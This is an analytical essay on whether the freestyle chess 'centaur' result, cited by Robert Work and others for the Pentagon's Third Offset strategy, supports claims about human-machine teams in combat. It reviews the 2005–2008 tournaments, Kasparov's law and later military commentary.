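# Does the Freestyle Chess Analogy Transfer to Combat?

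## What are freestyle chess and the Third Offset strategy?

In freestyle chess, players may use computers, reference books and other people's advice during the game. Its best-known tournaments took place online between 2005 and 2008. The Third Offset strategy, made public in November 2014, was an effort by the US Department of Defense to restore the country's shrinking military lead over Russia and China, chiefly through artificial intelligence and autonomous systems. In 2015, Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, used the example of a freestyle tournament won by two amateurs with three personal computers to illustrate how people and machines might make decisions together in war.

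### Engines, clocks and ratings

A chess engine is a program that plays or analyses chess by combining search with evaluation. It searches by working through its legal moves in the current position, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on. A typical position has about thirty legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each side already gives some 800,000 sequences. No engine can follow them all to the end of the game, so at some depth it stops and evaluates, scoring each position it has reached by how promising it looks. An evaluation might count the pieces on each side and the safety of each king. The engine then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side always picks its best move, and plays the move that comes out highest. Programmers call this procedure minimax. A refinement called alpha-beta pruning lets the engine abandon a line of play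 once that line can no longer affect the choice.

For decades programmers wrote the evaluation rules by hand and got much of their progress from faster hardware. In 1978 Belle, an engine with purpose-built circuits, could search around thirty million positions in three minutes. Today's leading engines use neural networks for evaluation. The older engines almost never missed a short tactical trick, because their search covered it. They were less reliable when a move's consequences lay beyond what they could search and the choice depended on the evaluation score, so a strong human could sometimes improve on their choices.

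The depth of the search depends on how much time is available. A time control is the rule that limits each player's thinking time. "60 minutes plus 15 seconds" gives each side an hour for the whole game and another 15 seconds for every move, and a player who runs out of time normally loses. The International Chess Federation (FIDE, 2023) requires at least 120 minutes a side for 60 moves, or two minutes a move on average, in ordinary rated games that involve strong masters.

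Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score in a single game is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* gives the formula as a close approximation to the tables the federation uses in practice. If a player rated 2700 faces one rated 2500, the rating difference D is 200, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. Over a hundred games, that player should score about 76 points.

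The formula does not specify how a player earns those points. A player could score them with 76 wins and 24 losses, or with 52 wins and 48 draws, without losing a game. Ratings are also comparable only within the pool of players who earned them against one another. A rating of 3000 on a list of engines and one of 2700 on a list of grandmasters (players with the highest title in chess) are not on a common scale unless enough games link the two lists.

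### From Deep Blue to the freestyle tournaments

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in a six-game match, becoming the first computer to defeat a reigning world champion over a whole match. Kasparov had won their first match 4–2 the year before. He responded to the loss by proposing a format in which a human and a computer played on the same side.

Kasparov called the format advanced chess. He tried it in June 1998 in León, Spain, against another leading grandmaster, Veselin Topalov. Each player had an hour per game and consulted a computer running the engine Fritz 5 before choosing his own moves. Kasparov hoped this would produce blunder-free games of a higher standard than anyone had yet seen. The match ended 3–3, and León hosted more advanced chess events in the following years.

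Both players at León had an engine, so the match could not show whether an assisted grandmaster was stronger than an engine playing alone. Freestyle chess made that comparison possible by removing nearly all restrictions. After a small blitz event in 2004, the main series began in May 2005 on Playchess, an internet server belonging to the German chess-software company ChessBase, with sponsorship from the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi. "In Freestyle Chess everything is allowed," the organisers explained in ChessBase's *The $20,000 free-for-all chess tournament* (2005). Entrants could consult several engines and opening books, work in teams, or phone a former world champion. ChessBase announced that the winner would receive half of the $20,000 and that anyone without a grandmaster or international master title would have to start in a qualifying tournament.

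Playchess called a human and a machine playing together a "centaur", and most entrants played that way. Others let their computers play on their own, according to ChessBase's *Eleven qualify for main Freestyle tournament*. A freestyle tournament could therefore include both centaurs of very different quality and unattended engines, all competing for the same prize.

The 2005 qualifier allowed 25 minutes plus 10 seconds a move, an average of 35 seconds a move in a 60-move game. In 2006 the organisers raised the limit to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move, which raised that average to 75 seconds. The correspondence-chess grandmaster Arno Nickel, in *Who will be the next Freestyle Champion*, called the longer limit "much more human-like", but it was still well short of what FIDE requires for masters playing without computer help. The eighth and last event, in spring 2008, drew more than 90 players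 and teams from about 25 countries to its main tournament, ChessBase reported.

"Freestyle chess" is now also the brand of a professional tour in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces before each game so that memorised openings are of little use. A search for the term today will mostly turn up this tour. Magnus Carlsen, Levon Aronian and Fabiano Caruana head the list of players who qualified on their 2025 points for an event under FIDE regulations. They play without engines, so nothing about human-machine teams follows from their results.

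### The Third Offset strategy

The word "offset" comes from the Cold War. In the transcript of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*, Work explained that American planners look for an advantage that cancels out a rival's numbers of tanks, ships and aircraft, rather than trying to match them. The purpose is to deter a war between great powers.

*The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies* (Work and Palomeros, 2015) describes two earlier offset strategies. In the early 1950s, President Eisenhower estimated that holding off 175 Soviet divisions in Europe would take 92 American and allied divisions. The West could not afford that many, so he relied on nuclear weapons instead. That threat lost its credibility once the Soviet Union had built a comparable arsenal, and in the 1970s the Pentagon turned to highly accurate conventional weapons, along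 with the sensors and communications to direct them. By 1984, according to Work, the Soviet General Staff had concluded that these weapons could do the job of tactical nuclear ones.

By 2014 other countries were acquiring similar guided weapons. On 15 November 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a new initiative and put Work in charge of it, according to AIP's *Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative* (2014). Before becoming the Pentagon's second-in-command, Work had served in the Marine Corps and as under-secretary of the Navy, and had run the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The speaker who introduced him at Brookings (2016) called him the father of the third offset. But Work told the Reagan forum that it would be a failure if people remembered it as "Bob Work's Third Offset Strategy".

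He had a particular kind of war in mind. The opponent would have guided missiles as numerous and accurate as the American ones. US forces would have to fight their way into the region and then fight inside it, under heavy cyber attack and electronic jamming the whole time. Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, set out five building blocks for such a war:

1. **Learning machines:** systems that sift intelligence for signs of an attack, and that respond to missiles, jamming or cyber attacks too fast for a person to handle.
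2. **Human-machine collaboration:** machines that help people make better decisions, such as the F-35 pilot's helmet, which displays what the aircraft's computers have made of the data from its sensors.
3. **Assisted human operations:** equipment that helps a person do a task, such as wearable electronics or perhaps exoskeletons.
4. **Human-machine combat teaming:** people operating together with unmanned systems, such as an Apache helicopter with a Gray Eagle drone.
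5. **Autonomous weapons:** networked weapons, which Work also described as semi-autonomous, built to keep functioning under jamming and cyber attack.

The second and fourth blocks have similar names, and Work often ran them together as "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming". In collaboration, a machine supplies analysis that should help a person make a better or quicker decision. In combat teaming, the machine is a separate vehicle or aircraft that carries out part of the mission. A commander who uses software to choose between two routes is collaborating with a machine, while a pilot who sends a drone ahead along one of them is engaged in combat teaming. Work brought up chess under collaboration, and it fits there because a centaur's whole task is to choose moves, and nothing in a freestyle game corresponds to the drone.

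Work's example of the blocks working together shows where he expected the human to contribute. Seven missiles fly at a group of enemy ships. One climbs high, observes the ships' defences and reports anything unfamiliar over the network. A learning machine works out a response and passes it to the mission commander, who has the time between salvos to think and adjust the next one. Work expected much less time in missile defence, and he was content for a machine to act there without waiting for a person, as Israel's Iron Dome already did when it let a rocket fall on empty ground. The strategy therefore required a person with a machine to do better than the machine alone in enough important decisions, but not in every decision in a war.

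### What an argument by analogy needs

An argument by analogy draws a conclusion about one case, the target, from a more familiar case, the source. Here the source is freestyle chess and the target is combat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic pattern: the source and target are alike in some known respects, and the source has a further feature, so the target probably has that feature or a similar one.

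Bad arguments fit this pattern as easily as good ones, and counting similarities does not tell them apart. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have living creatures because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and rotate, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but they do very little to explain why there is life on Earth. Galileo relied on far fewer similarities when he inferred that the moon has mountains. He saw points of light on its dark side, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and knew that mountain tops on Earth catch the sun before the land around them. His argument was strong because he knew what caused the effect on Earth and had good reason to think that light and shadow behaved the same way on the moon.

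The philosopher Paul Bartha built this difference into two conditions. There must be a clear connection, within the source, between the similarities and the feature in question, and there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference standing in the way. Add the obvious requirement that the claim about the source be true, and the chess argument faces three tests:

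1. Human-engine teams really did outplay both engines on their own and strong human players.
2. There is an identifiable reason why they did.
3. The same reason is at work in combat.

The tests also show which differences between chess and combat matter. A difference is relevant if it affects the reason the centaurs succeeded. The fact that nobody dies in chess doesn't by itself weaken the analogy, just as having two sides and a winner in both activities doesn't by itself strengthen it. Suppose the centaurs won because a person had about a minute to compare two engines that disagreed. The analogy would then fail in that respect for a fight that allows two seconds, but it may still hold for a staff planning next week's operations.

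An analogy needs more support if it is meant to make a conclusion probable than if it is meant only to show that an idea deserves investigation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses this distinction at length. In his December 2015 speech, Work called the five building blocks a hypothesis, and he expected the 2017 budget to put $12 billion to $15 billion into wargames, experiments and demonstrations to test it. A suggestive result from chess is a fair reason to run a wargame, but settling whether a particular weapon should wait for a human decision would take much stronger evidence.

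## What did Pentagon leaders say chess had shown?

Robert Work told the freestyle chess story in at least four speeches in 2015, and his claim changed over the year. In April he said that a human and a machine together always win. In September he said they win 70 percent of the time. In November and December he described a single tournament. His wording matters because the April claim would need a long record of games to support it, while the last would need only one result.

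### Work's four speeches

On 8 April 2015, Work spoke at a strategy conference in Carlisle, Pennsylvania. The U.S. Army War College's *Army Strategy Conference 2015 to explore* (2015) lists him first among the speakers. Most of the speech dealt with threats to ground troops, such as guided rockets, radio jamming and cyber attacks on command networks. Work said the Army needed a successor to AirLand Battle, its 1980s doctrine for hitting Soviet reinforcements before they reached the front. He didn't know what the successor would look like but offered what he called a hypothesis.

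Work took the chess example from *Average Is Over* (2013), a book by Tyler Cowen, an economist and keen chess player. Work said people had wrongly believed that a machine would never beat a human at chess because it had no intuition. He then said Cowen had found that a man and a machine together "always beats the machine and always beats the man", according to the transcript in the Department of Defense's *Army War College Strategy Conference*. Work believed the third offset would center on the same kind of pairing on land, at sea and in the air, and that the people who fight in each would have to work out the rules for themselves.

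In the transcript, the game appears as "three-play chess" and Work's military version as "three-play combat", almost certainly because the transcriber misheard "freestyle". A Pentagon news report on the speech, *Work Details the Future of War at Army Defense College*, has "free-play combat" instead. So a search of the official record for "freestyle" can easily miss the speech.

Work applied the idea to far more than choosing moves. For commanders planning a campaign, he had in mind software that searches large amounts of data. For an infantry squad, he imagined ground robots and small drones. In the terms he used in December, the first is collaboration and the second is combat teaming. He was less certain about combat than about chess. He asked the War College to think about how far to take the idea, where the Army would be comfortable with machines making decisions, and where it would want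 to keep a person involved.

Work gave the second speech on 10 September at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. According to Defense News, he described freestyle chess as a computer running through the possibilities and presenting them to a human, who then uses them. He said that "in 70 percent of the time" the pair "will routinely beat humans and routinely beat machines alone", and that the Pentagon wanted to aim for this.

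The 70 percent figure has no known source. Work gave none, Defense News didn't add one, and the number is missing from the chess passages of his November and December speeches. Defense News took some of its quotations from a late draft the Pentagon had supplied, without marking which ones, so it isn't clear whether Work had prepared the figure or improvised it. Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a study he presented as relevant to Cowen's book, is an obvious place to look. In its older version, Regan used an engine to analyse games from the freestyle tournaments and from computer-only events, but that kind of analysis measures the quality of the moves, not how often teams beat engines.

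It is also unclear what the figure would measure. It could be the share of games that teams won, the share of points they scored, or the share of tournaments in which a team came first. If it was the share of points, 70 percent corresponds to a lead of about 147 rating points under the Elo formula. But one figure for both opponents would be a loose summary at best, because a team can't have the same lead over engines and people unless the two are equally strong, and by 2015 engines were well ahead. If a team led an engine by 147 points and the engine led a grandmaster by 200, the team would lead the grandmaster by 347 points and score about 88 percent.

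At the Reagan National Defense Forum in California on 7 November, Work told a story instead of citing percentages. He said everybody had thought it a big deal when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but something bigger happened in 2005. Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* quotes him saying that "two amateur chess players using three PCs" had won $20,000 "against a field of supercomputers and grandmasters". In fact, $20,000 was the whole prize fund. Pellerin (2015), reporting for the Pentagon, followed Work's story with a line from a book review by Kasparov: "Human strategic guidance combined with the tactical acuity of a computer was overwhelming."

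By 14 December, when Work spoke at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Kasparov's explanation had become part of the story. Work said the two amateurs had "defeated a field of chess champions, grand masters, and machines themselves", then went straight on to Kasparov, human strategy and the "tactical acuity of a computer". As transcribed, this makes Kasparov sound like a member of the winning team, when he was only commenting on the result. In May 2016, according to Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), Work defined human-machine collaboration as using the tactical acuity of a computer to help a human make better decisions, so the definition of a Pentagon programme now included a phrase from a description of one chess tournament.

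The story of the two amateurs is more accurate than "always", but it supports a weaker conclusion. A tournament win shows that a human-machine team *can* beat grandmasters and engines, but not that teams usually do, or that a typical team would have finished ahead of a typical engine.

### Matheny and Scharre

Two other people made stronger claims that autumn. One was Jason Matheny, then the director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Route Fifty's *Man-machine combo key to future Defense innovation* quotes him at the 2015 Defense One Summit describing a popular theory that a mediocre player with a mediocre chess computer "can beat any grandmaster and any top-of-the-art chess computer".

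In Work's account, amateurs had won one event. Matheny claimed that an average team could beat anyone, which is much easier to disprove. But he drew only a modest lesson, that there was "something to be said for" working out how best to pair intelligence analysts with machines, and a far weaker claim about chess would have supported it. His conclusion also depends much less on chess resembling combat, because analysts often have hours or days to reach a judgement and are not under fire.

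Paul Scharre, by contrast, drew a much bigger conclusion from a similar claim. He ran a programme on future warfare at CNAS that Work had founded before joining the Pentagon. Two days after the Reagan forum, Scharre (2015) wrote in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* that machines were better at chess than people, but that the best players in the world weren't machines either. Human-machine teams, he wrote, "are the best in chess and they will be the best in combat". He didn't explain why the second half of that sentence should follow from the first, though it would be unfair to expect a full defence in a short note offering him to the press for interviews. It is still the plainest statement of the analogy that anyone in this group made, and it contains no exceptions. The claim about chess is also in the present tense, so it needed to be true of the engines of 2015 as well as those of 2005.

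### The argument, step by step

None of the three men set the argument out in full. With the unstated steps filled in, it goes like this:

1. In freestyle chess, human-engine teams reliably beat both strong human players and engines playing alone.
2. They won because the partners were good at different things. The engine was better at tactical calculation and the human was better at strategy.
3. Combat decisions call for the same two abilities, and military machines will be weak where the chess engines were weak.
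4. People in combat will have enough time, and good enough information, to guide and correct their machines as the chess players did.
5. Therefore, human-machine teams will beat both people alone and machines alone in combat.

Work added a further argument about the United States and its rivals:

6. American forces have better people, and authoritarian rivals will prefer to automate fully.
7. Therefore, the United States will gain more from human-machine teams than its rivals will.

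Steps 1 and 2 are about chess and can be tested against the games. Step 1 includes the word "reliably" because one surprise result in 2005 would not be enough to support step 5. Step 2 came from Kasparov, and step 3 depends on it.

Steps 3 and 4 apply the conclusion from chess to war, and they got the least attention. Work came closest to defending step 3 when he said that automated systems rely on old data while a "thinking adversary" keeps changing strategy. He also accepted that step 4 fails in missile and cyber defence, so his version of step 5 was narrower than Scharre's. He expected teams to win only where people had time to contribute.

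A military strategy also has to work for decades, and chess engines were improving every year. Even if steps 1 and 2 were true in 2005, the conclusion would hold for the 2020s or 2030s only if people kept adding something as the machines got better.

### What the example did for the Pentagon

In London, Work said that many people heard "human-machine collaboration" and thought of killer robots, or of turning everything over to machines. He answered that fear with freestyle chess, in which the computer only makes suggestions and the human decides. Breaking Defense noted that this appealed to armed forces that were uneasy about letting robots decide to use lethal force.

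The reply combined two separate reasons for keeping people in charge. The moral reason, which Work gave repeatedly, is that only humans should decide to use lethal force. The practical reason is that a team with a human in it fights better. Chess can support only the practical reason. As long as centaurs were winning, both reasons favored keeping people in charge. If machines ever did better alone, the two reasons would conflict, and the Pentagon would have to decide whether to keep a person in the decision even though performance would suffer.

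The example also helped Work argue that his strategy was about people. Much of the new technology was commercial, so rivals could buy or copy it. Scharre told Breaking Defense that software can be copied endlessly, while good people, training, doctrine and experimentation are much harder to copy. If both sides have similar machines, the side with the better human partners should win.

At CNAS, Work turned this into a prediction about his opponents. He quoted Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, who expected fully robotic units capable of fighting independently. Work hypothesized that authoritarian governments see people as the weak link and so "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". His evidence was one Cold War case, the Soviet Union's plan to completely automate its own network of sensors and long-range weapons.

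He also became less sure how long the American advantage would last. In April he said he was confident of "an enduring advantage in our people". In December the journalist Sydney Freedberg asked him whether the United States had anything that China or Russia couldn't duplicate. Work answered that he wouldn't promise an enduring advantage in people, only a marked one at the start. If rivals learned to trust their junior officers and let them make mistakes, he said, "that's going to be a problem".

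The chess story is an odd choice for this part of the case. In 2005, grandmasters with engines lost to two amateurs, which suggests that skill at chess mattered less than skill at working with the machines. The Pentagon could still claim an advantage in training and experimentation, as Scharre did. But the experience of American officers, by itself, looks more like the grandmasters' skill than the amateurs'.

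The third offset didn't depend on chess, however. Greg Grant, who helped Work develop the strategy, traced its central hypothesis to a study by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers. In *Interview with Greg Grant* (Manea, 2025), he said that the more AI and autonomy the military put into its networks of sensors and weapons, the greater its potential advantage. Work told the Reagan forum that the board's members believed AI had reached a turning point but couldn't prove it.

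Grant also remembered that people in the Pentagon struggled to see what AI could do for them, and that Work wanted something concrete to show them. Grant was explaining the origins of Project Maven, an effort to get AI to troops in the field, and he didn't mention chess. But a story about two amateurs and three PCs would also have been a concrete example to use in a speech.

In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, given in Brussels in the spring of 2016, Work talked about Go instead of chess. Google's AlphaGo program, playing without a human partner, had just beaten a leading human player in four games out of five, years earlier than Work had expected. Work used the match to show how quickly AI was improving, and then argued for closer cooperation between people and machines, as he had before.

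### Elkus's doubts

Adam Elkus, then a doctoral student in computational social science, was sympathetic to the plan but wary of it in *Man, the Machine, and War*, published in War on the Rocks. He didn't question the chess results, and he described centaur chess much as Work did. He also pointed out that the idea was far older than freestyle chess. In 1960 the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider had proposed a "man-computer symbiosis" for tasks such as planning a battle. People would set the goals and judge the results, while computers did the routine work.

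Elkus agreed with Work that full automation was out of the question, because replacing people often creates unintended problems. But he worried about whether the military could build teams of people and machines that worked. People have limited attention, and they would have to control complicated machines through an interface in the middle of a fight. The machines themselves were narrow and often brittle, so they could fail badly in situations their designers hadn't expected. Someone would also have to put existing military doctrine and habits of command into a form that a computer could process. A chess team has almost none of this work to do, because an engine already has the complete rules and the exact position of every piece.

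These points mostly concern steps 3 and 4. Elkus also warned that bureaucratic inertia could stop the effort, and that opposition to machines making decisions in war could bring legal trouble and deter the engineers the Pentagon wanted to hire. Because the technology was largely commercial, Russia and China could also respond with their own human-machine teams. This last objection is a serious one for step 7 because, even if the chess analogy is right and centaurs are the best fighters in the world, they could still give the United States no lasting advantage.

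### Kasparov's law in later military writing

By 2021 Work was taking a different lesson from the same tournament. In a webinar that year, he relied on what people now call Kasparov's law, which holds that a weak human with a machine and a better process beats both a strong machine alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process. Acquisition Talk's *Human-machine teaming and the future of Great Power Competition* (2021) carries an excerpt and identifies him as the speaker, and Hudson Institute's *Implementing Decision-Centric Warfare and the Future of Joint Command and Control* (2021) confirms that he was on the panel on 24 March.

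Work treated this as a warning. He said Americans like to say that their combat experience gives them the stronger humans and that China has nothing comparable. But if Kasparov was right, inexperienced Chinese forces with better processes could beat experienced American ones. Work had thus arrived at the difficulty with step 6 himself. He also changed the meaning of "processes" to algorithms throughout the force, whereas Kasparov had been impressed by how skilfully the amateurs handled their computers. On Work's reading, the side with the better software has the advantage, and Scharre had called software easy to copy.

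The blog's author added that, as far as he knew, AI systems now outperformed human-machine teams at chess. He thought Work's conclusion would still hold because war is so much more open-ended. He may be right, but if war is too different from chess for the engines' later success to count, it may also be too different for the centaurs' earlier success to count. Anyone who wants to keep the centaurs' result and discard the engines' has to identify a difference between chess and war that affects only the engines' result.

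*Weak Human, Strong Force* (Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues, 2022), written by serving officers and defence specialists, argues that the "weak human" in Kasparov's law is still a trained one, because the two amateurs understood how their computers worked and knew what to ask them. It concludes that the armed forces should look for the same ability. It proposes adding data interpretation and machine logic to military entrance exams, rewarding troops who complete related online courses, and teaching officers more about AI.

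Its best evidence comes from aircraft. When the Air Force introduced a system that automatically pulls an F-16 out of a dive before it hits the ground, early versions sometimes took over when there was no danger, and many pilots began switching it off. The system improved, but pilots still distrusted it, and they kept it on during most missions only after several policy orders and a turnover of personnel. In a separate Pentagon programme on automated air combat, one pilot disabled the AI before it did anything. Phillips-Levine and colleagues concluded that the military should be prepared to remove operators who keep overriding their machines without good reason.

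These cases are good evidence for the advice on training, since people who misjudge a machine will use it badly. They are weaker evidence that teams beat machines, because the F-16 pilots who switched off a reliable system made themselves less safe. The article allows for this by separating two kinds of work. In air combat and missile defence, where a person may be too slow to react, it recommends trusting a proven system and leaving it alone. In intelligence analysis, where the evidence is ambiguous and there is more time, it calls for people who understand the system well enough to question its conclusions.

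William Barry, Chase Metcalf and Aaron Wilcox of the Army War College narrowed the analogy further in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. They still call chess a helpful comparison, but they accept that a human adds nothing when players have only 30 to 60 seconds per move. At the tactical level, they expect armies to drift towards what the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke call minotaurs, teams in which the machine directs the people. They would keep the centaur for the top of the command structure, where leaders decide whether to start a war and how to end one.

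Speaking at the same college in April 2015, Work had pictured centaurs at every level down to the infantry squad. Barry and his colleagues think machine control may be appropriate at that level. They argue for human control at the top partly on grounds of performance, since they expect people to supply creativity and foresight, and partly on grounds of moral judgement. A chess tournament offers no evidence about moral judgement.

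## What did the freestyle tournaments show?

Human-engine teams won most of the main freestyle events between 2005 and 2008, and in 2014 they were still slightly ahead of engines playing alone. But their lead was much smaller than Robert Work's speeches suggested. In the 2014 games against engines, the teams scored 55.7 percent, which is equivalent to a lead of about 40 rating points and could be partly luck. The two amateurs who won in 2005 had a good method, though they didn't stay at the top for long.

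### The 2005 tournament

The first event had three stages. Forty-eight entrants from twenty countries played in the qualifier at the end of May. Eleven advanced to an eight-round main tournament, where they joined grandmasters, international masters (the next title down) and the leading computer teams. Forty-three entrants started that stage, and eight advanced to a knockout of four-game matches. Each side had 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move in the main tournament and the knockout.

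Most people expected Hydra to win. Hydra was a chess machine with purpose-built hardware, developed by the Abu Dhabi group that sponsored the tournament, and two versions took part. The 16-processor version played as Zor_Champ with no human involvement and finished 24th, scoring 3½ out of 8. The 32-processor version had some human help and finished 16th with 4 points. In an interview in ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), the Hydra team said it had installed the larger version only two days before the start and hadn't fully tested it.

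Hydra's failure is weak evidence that machines needed people. The version with human help scored only half a point more than the version without, and each played eight games.

The knockout gives a clearer comparison. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. The only unattended machine was Dieb Fritz, a four-processor server that could examine about five million positions a second. It lost to Vladimir Kosyrev, a Russian grandmaster with a weaker computer. In one game Kosyrev spent more than twenty moves steering towards an endgame in which the machine's bishop was stuck behind its own pawns. The commentator thought that only a person could have planned so far ahead. This is a good example of what a strong player could add in 2005, but it is only one match. Nobody can calculate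 a success rate from the quarter-finalists without also knowing how many unattended engines started the main tournament.

Two amateurs won the tournament four days after ChessBase concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the most powerful chess player in the world.

### How ZackS won

The amateurs entered as ZackS. Zackary Stephen was a 24-year-old database administrator with a master's degree in statistics, and Steven Cramton, 28, coached soccer at a school in New Hampshire. Stephen's US rating was just under 1400 and Cramton's was 1685, both ordinary for club players. Some grandmasters in the tournament were rated about 1,000 points higher. By the Elo formula, a player 1,000 points behind should score about one point in 317 games, so Stephen and Cramton would have had almost no chance without their computers.

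They kept their identities secret until the end because they wanted their opponents to take them seriously. Some spectators suspected that Garry Kasparov was helping them. He wasn't, but he pointed out that the rules would have allowed it.

They described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three ordinary PCs, one of which belonged to Cramton's father. The fastest Pentium usually ran the engine Shredder 8, an AMD machine ran Fritz 8 or Junior 7, and an older Pentium ran Junior 7. For each important decision they picked candidate moves, usually three or fewer, either from their own experience of similar positions or because the engines agreed on them. Stephen and Cramton then analysed different candidates. When one of them found something promising, they looked at it together and compared Shredder's and Fritz's evaluations.

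The pair also knew their engines very well. Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on the Playchess server, and the pair had learned how each program tended to evaluate particular kinds of position. They believed this helped them get around the horizon effect, an engine's inability to account for anything beyond the depth where its search stops. A person can push the horizon back by entering the first few moves of a line and letting the engine search again from there.

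ZackS did much of their work before a game began, as the final against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov shows. Dobrov had help from computers and a colleague rated above 2600. After two draws, ZackS switched to a backup opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. Their sixteenth move came from a correspondence game Stephen had found months earlier. By then, the 15-second bonus for each move had left them with two minutes more than they had started with, while Dobrov was down to about 54 minutes.

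They later used the extra time to explore the position. At move 23 the engines almost unanimously recommended a quiet pawn move, but the pair played a queen move that made it more awkward for Dobrov to advance his central pawns. Fritz's evaluation a few moves later slightly favored Dobrov, but he resigned on move 58. A draw in the fourth game gave them the match by 2½ to 1½, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005).

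In very complicated positions, an hour a game wasn't always long enough for the method to reach a conclusion. In their quarter-final against the international master Jörg Blauert, who played as Rentner2, they spent a long time on a knight sacrifice, failed to resolve it and ended up in a position they thought was probably lost.

Work got the main facts of this story right, except for the first prize, which was $10,000. The phrase "a field of supercomputers and grandmasters", which Breaking Defense quoted from his speech, is more misleading, because the grandmasters also had computers. All three of ZackS's knockout opponents were titled players using engines. The pair finished well ahead of both Hydras and Dieb Fritz in the main tournament, but they won the prize in matches against other centaurs. Those matches show that some human-engine teams are better than others, which is not the claim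 Work needed.

### Can one tournament support Kasparov's law?

Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, gave two explanations of the 2005 results, and the Pentagon's version mixed them up. In the first, he wrote that Hydra was no match for a strong human with a relatively weak laptop. The line about human strategy that Work borrowed belongs to this explanation. The second was about the surprise victory of two amateurs at the end. Kasparov wrote that they beat opponents who understood chess better through their skill at "coaching" their computers to look very deeply into positions.

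Work applied that line to the amateurs. But Stephen and Cramton were probably the weaker strategists in every knockout match they played. If Kasparov was right, they won because they were better at running an analysis.

Kasparov's law is based on a passage containing the formula "weak human + machine + better process". Kasparov wrote the passage in the past tense, about one event, and didn't call it a law.

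Engines could plausibly help a better process outweigh a stronger player by reducing the stronger player's advantage. Kasparov beat Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month before they drew their engine-assisted match in León. He thought the engines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. If engines can close a gap like that between two of the world's best players, they can also close much of the gap between an amateur and a grandmaster, which makes differences in how well people use their engines matter more.

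However, the 2005 result can't establish the law, because even if all eight quarter-finalists had been equally strong, each would have had one chance in eight of winning the knockout. ZackS's earlier results are more impressive. The pair won the qualifier with 6 out of 7 and the main tournament with 6½ out of 8, each time a full point ahead of anyone else. That is 83 percent over 15 games, or about 280 rating points better than their average opponent. This score is hard to attribute to luck, though many of those opponents were weaker than those in the knockout.

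A bigger problem is that nobody measured the teams' processes before the tournament. Kasparov inferred from ZackS's win that the team had the better process, and if "better" is judged that way, almost any result would fit the law. A fair test would define a good process in advance, such as comparing two engines on every critical move, and then check whether teams that followed it did better over many events.

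The closest thing to such a test is the same pair's later record, which is mixed. They missed the final of the second event. Nickel wrote in *Fall of Favourites at 4th PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that they "couldn't keep it up", although at least one of them reached the fourth final under the name Elissa. In the sixth event, ZackS came 54th out of 112. The freestyle rating list in Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007) puts the team 33rd out of 118, with a rating of 2616 after 65 games. The leading regular team, Rajlich, had a rating of 2740, which implies an expected score of about 67 percent against ZackS.

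ChessBase reported that Cramton then qualified for the eighth final, in 2008, under another name. So the two were well above the average entrant for years, but 2005 was their best result. Either their process was never as superior as it looked, or other teams had caught up.

The later tournaments better support the idea that titles mattered little. About 20 titled players entered the sixth event, but no grandmaster reached the final. Most grandmasters had also lost before the final of the fourth event to what Nickel called computer experts with powerful machines. But these experts were rarely "weak humans". Vasik Rajlich, whose team won the third and sixth events, was an international master and had written Rybka, one of the strongest engines of the time.

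### Engines led and teams won, 2006 to 2008

Unattended engines did much better in the later events than they had in 2005. In at least three of them an engine finished first in the main tournament, and each time somebody else won the final:

| Event | First in the main tournament | Winner of the final |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2005 | ZackS (team) | ZackS (team) |
| Second, spring 2006 | Vvarkey (engine) | Zor_Champ (human role unclear) |
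| Fourth, autumn 2006 | Nebula (engine) | Xakru (team) |
| Sixth, summer 2007 | Mission Control (engine) | Rajlich (team) |

The second event is the hardest to classify and can't count as a clear win for either side. Zor_Champ, which had been Hydra playing without a human in 2005, won the final. The ChessBase notice of the result called the winner a team driven by Hydra, while the games database chessgames.com lists the player as *Zor Champ (Computer)*. Nickel had heard widespread rumours that the owner used Hydra "in centaur style" along with other engines, but he had no details because the owner kept his methods secret.

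The time limit may also have affected the results. The second final allowed only 45 minutes plus 5 seconds a move, and four of its eight finalists were pure engines. The organisers then went back to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds, a change that would give "the human component more opportunity for analysis", according to an announcement published with *Brilliancy in computer assisted chess* (Nickel, 2006). Adjusting the rules to keep people useful is reasonable in a sport, but it means that the results depend partly on a time limit the organisers chose with the human players in mind.

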